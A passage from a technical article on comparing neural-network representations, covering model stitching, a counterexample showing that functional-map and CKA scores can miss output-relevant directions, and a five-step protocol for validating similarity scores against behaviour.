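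The cat-and-dog example is consistent with this theorem because the two networks' representations support the same classifiers, even though their own final layers use those representations differently. High representational similarity can therefore guarantee that stitching will work without guaranteeing that the original models produce similar outputs.

Models that behave alike can still have dissimilar representations, because representations can differ in ways that don't matter for the task. One image model may keep information about the background and another about the lighting, while both recognise the animal perfectly. Neither representation would then contain enough information to reconstruct the other.

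Real models rarely allow exact reconstruction, so Almudévar and Ortega also tested the idea on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image models. They measured how much of one layer's variance a map could predict from the other, and took the lower of the figures for the two directions. When this figure was close to 100%, stitched models almost always kept at least 95% of the original accuracy. Stitching also often worked when the predicted variance was low. All the comparisons were within one family of architectures, and none involved transformers. Because the 95% refers to accuracy, the stitched and original models could still disagree on many items.

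Their results also show why a stitching test should run in both directions. A layer's input can be stitched perfectly into its output, because the layer itself is the required map, but stitching the output back into the input may fail if the layer discards information.

### A decisive direction that a smooth basis misses

Suppose model A represents 1,000 items as points spaced one unit apart along a line, with a second coordinate that alternates between 0.01 and −0.01. Its output is 100 times the second coordinate, so it alternates between 1 and −1. Model B represents the same items only by their positions on the line.

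The second coordinate changes the distance between adjacent points by only 0.02%, so the two neighbour graphs are almost identical and the functional map is close to the identity, up to arbitrary signs. The overlap and LFM similarity are close to 1, CKA rounds to 1, and the spectral distances are close to 0. Yet B contains almost none of the information that determines A's output. The best threshold on B's coordinate predicts the sign of A's output for only 501 of the 1,000 items.

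Stitching A into B works perfectly because the stitch can drop the second coordinate, but stitching B into A fails. In this case $\sqrt E$ is about 0.01 and $\kappa$ is 100, so the bound of Insulla and colleagues allows an error of about 1. A model that always answers 0 has the same error, so the bound is correct but does not guarantee that the stitch will work.

A functional map can also lose information that a linear map keeps. If two models are identical copies of A, a linear map between their vectors carries the second coordinate across exactly. But if the graph is a simple chain, the 50 smoothest non-constant patterns contain only 0.005% of the squared length of A's output function, so a functional map that uses them as its basis loses nearly all of the function.

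Real models are less extreme, but the deletion test on BERT shows that components with little variance can matter for behaviour. A researcher can check for this problem before computing any similarity score. Let $u$ list a model's output for each item, minus its average. The share of the output that the smooth basis can represent is

$$\frac{\|\Phi^\top u\|^2}{\|u\|^2},$$

where the columns of $\Phi$ are the unit-length basis patterns. If the share is small for the behaviour of interest, a score based on those patterns is unlikely to track it. A large share is necessary but not sufficient, because the models' final layers may still differ.

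### A test protocol

Someone who wants to rely on a functional-map score for a particular purpose could test it in five steps.

1. Choose the behaviour before computing any scores, and make it as detailed as the intended use requires. In the experiments of Almudévar and Ortega, pairs of image models looked more alike on 20 broad categories than on the 100 classes within them. A test on broad categories could therefore miss differences that matter.
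2. Collect perhaps 40 models and check that their behaviour varies by more than the noise in the test set. Split the models, not the pairs, into two groups of 20, and keep models from the same pretraining run together. Use one group to choose the layer, the graph settings and the number of eigenvectors. The other group then provides 190 pairs for the final test.
3. Compute the overlap between the smooth subspaces, CKA and Procrustes distance on the same items and layers. Include a simple predictor that ignores geometry, such as the accuracy gap on ordinary data when the target is accuracy on unusual data.
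4. Report each correlation with behaviour and the difference between the functional map's correlation and the others. To get confidence intervals, resample whole models and leave out any pair that matches a model with its own duplicate. For a significance test, shuffle the models' identities in the table of behavioural differences and recompute the correlation. Repeat the analysis with each model left out in turn, to find out whether one model is responsible for the result.
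5. Repeat the final test on another dataset without changing any settings, and report all the results. The reversal between SST-2 and MNLI shows how much this step can matter.

The protocol assumes a map computed from known matches. If the researcher fits a flexible map to data first, a good fit may not identify the right model. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 image models and the task of picking the odd one out of three pictures. They generated artificial answers from one model at a time, fitted a linear transformation of every model to those answers, and checked which model predicted new answers best. Even with millions of answers, the model that had produced them came first less than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

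Avitan and Golan attribute the mistakes mainly to how the fitted transformation changes each model's geometry. The same kind of test would suit estimated functional maps. Researchers could generate outputs from a known model, fit a map from every candidate, and count how often the best-fitting map comes from the known model.
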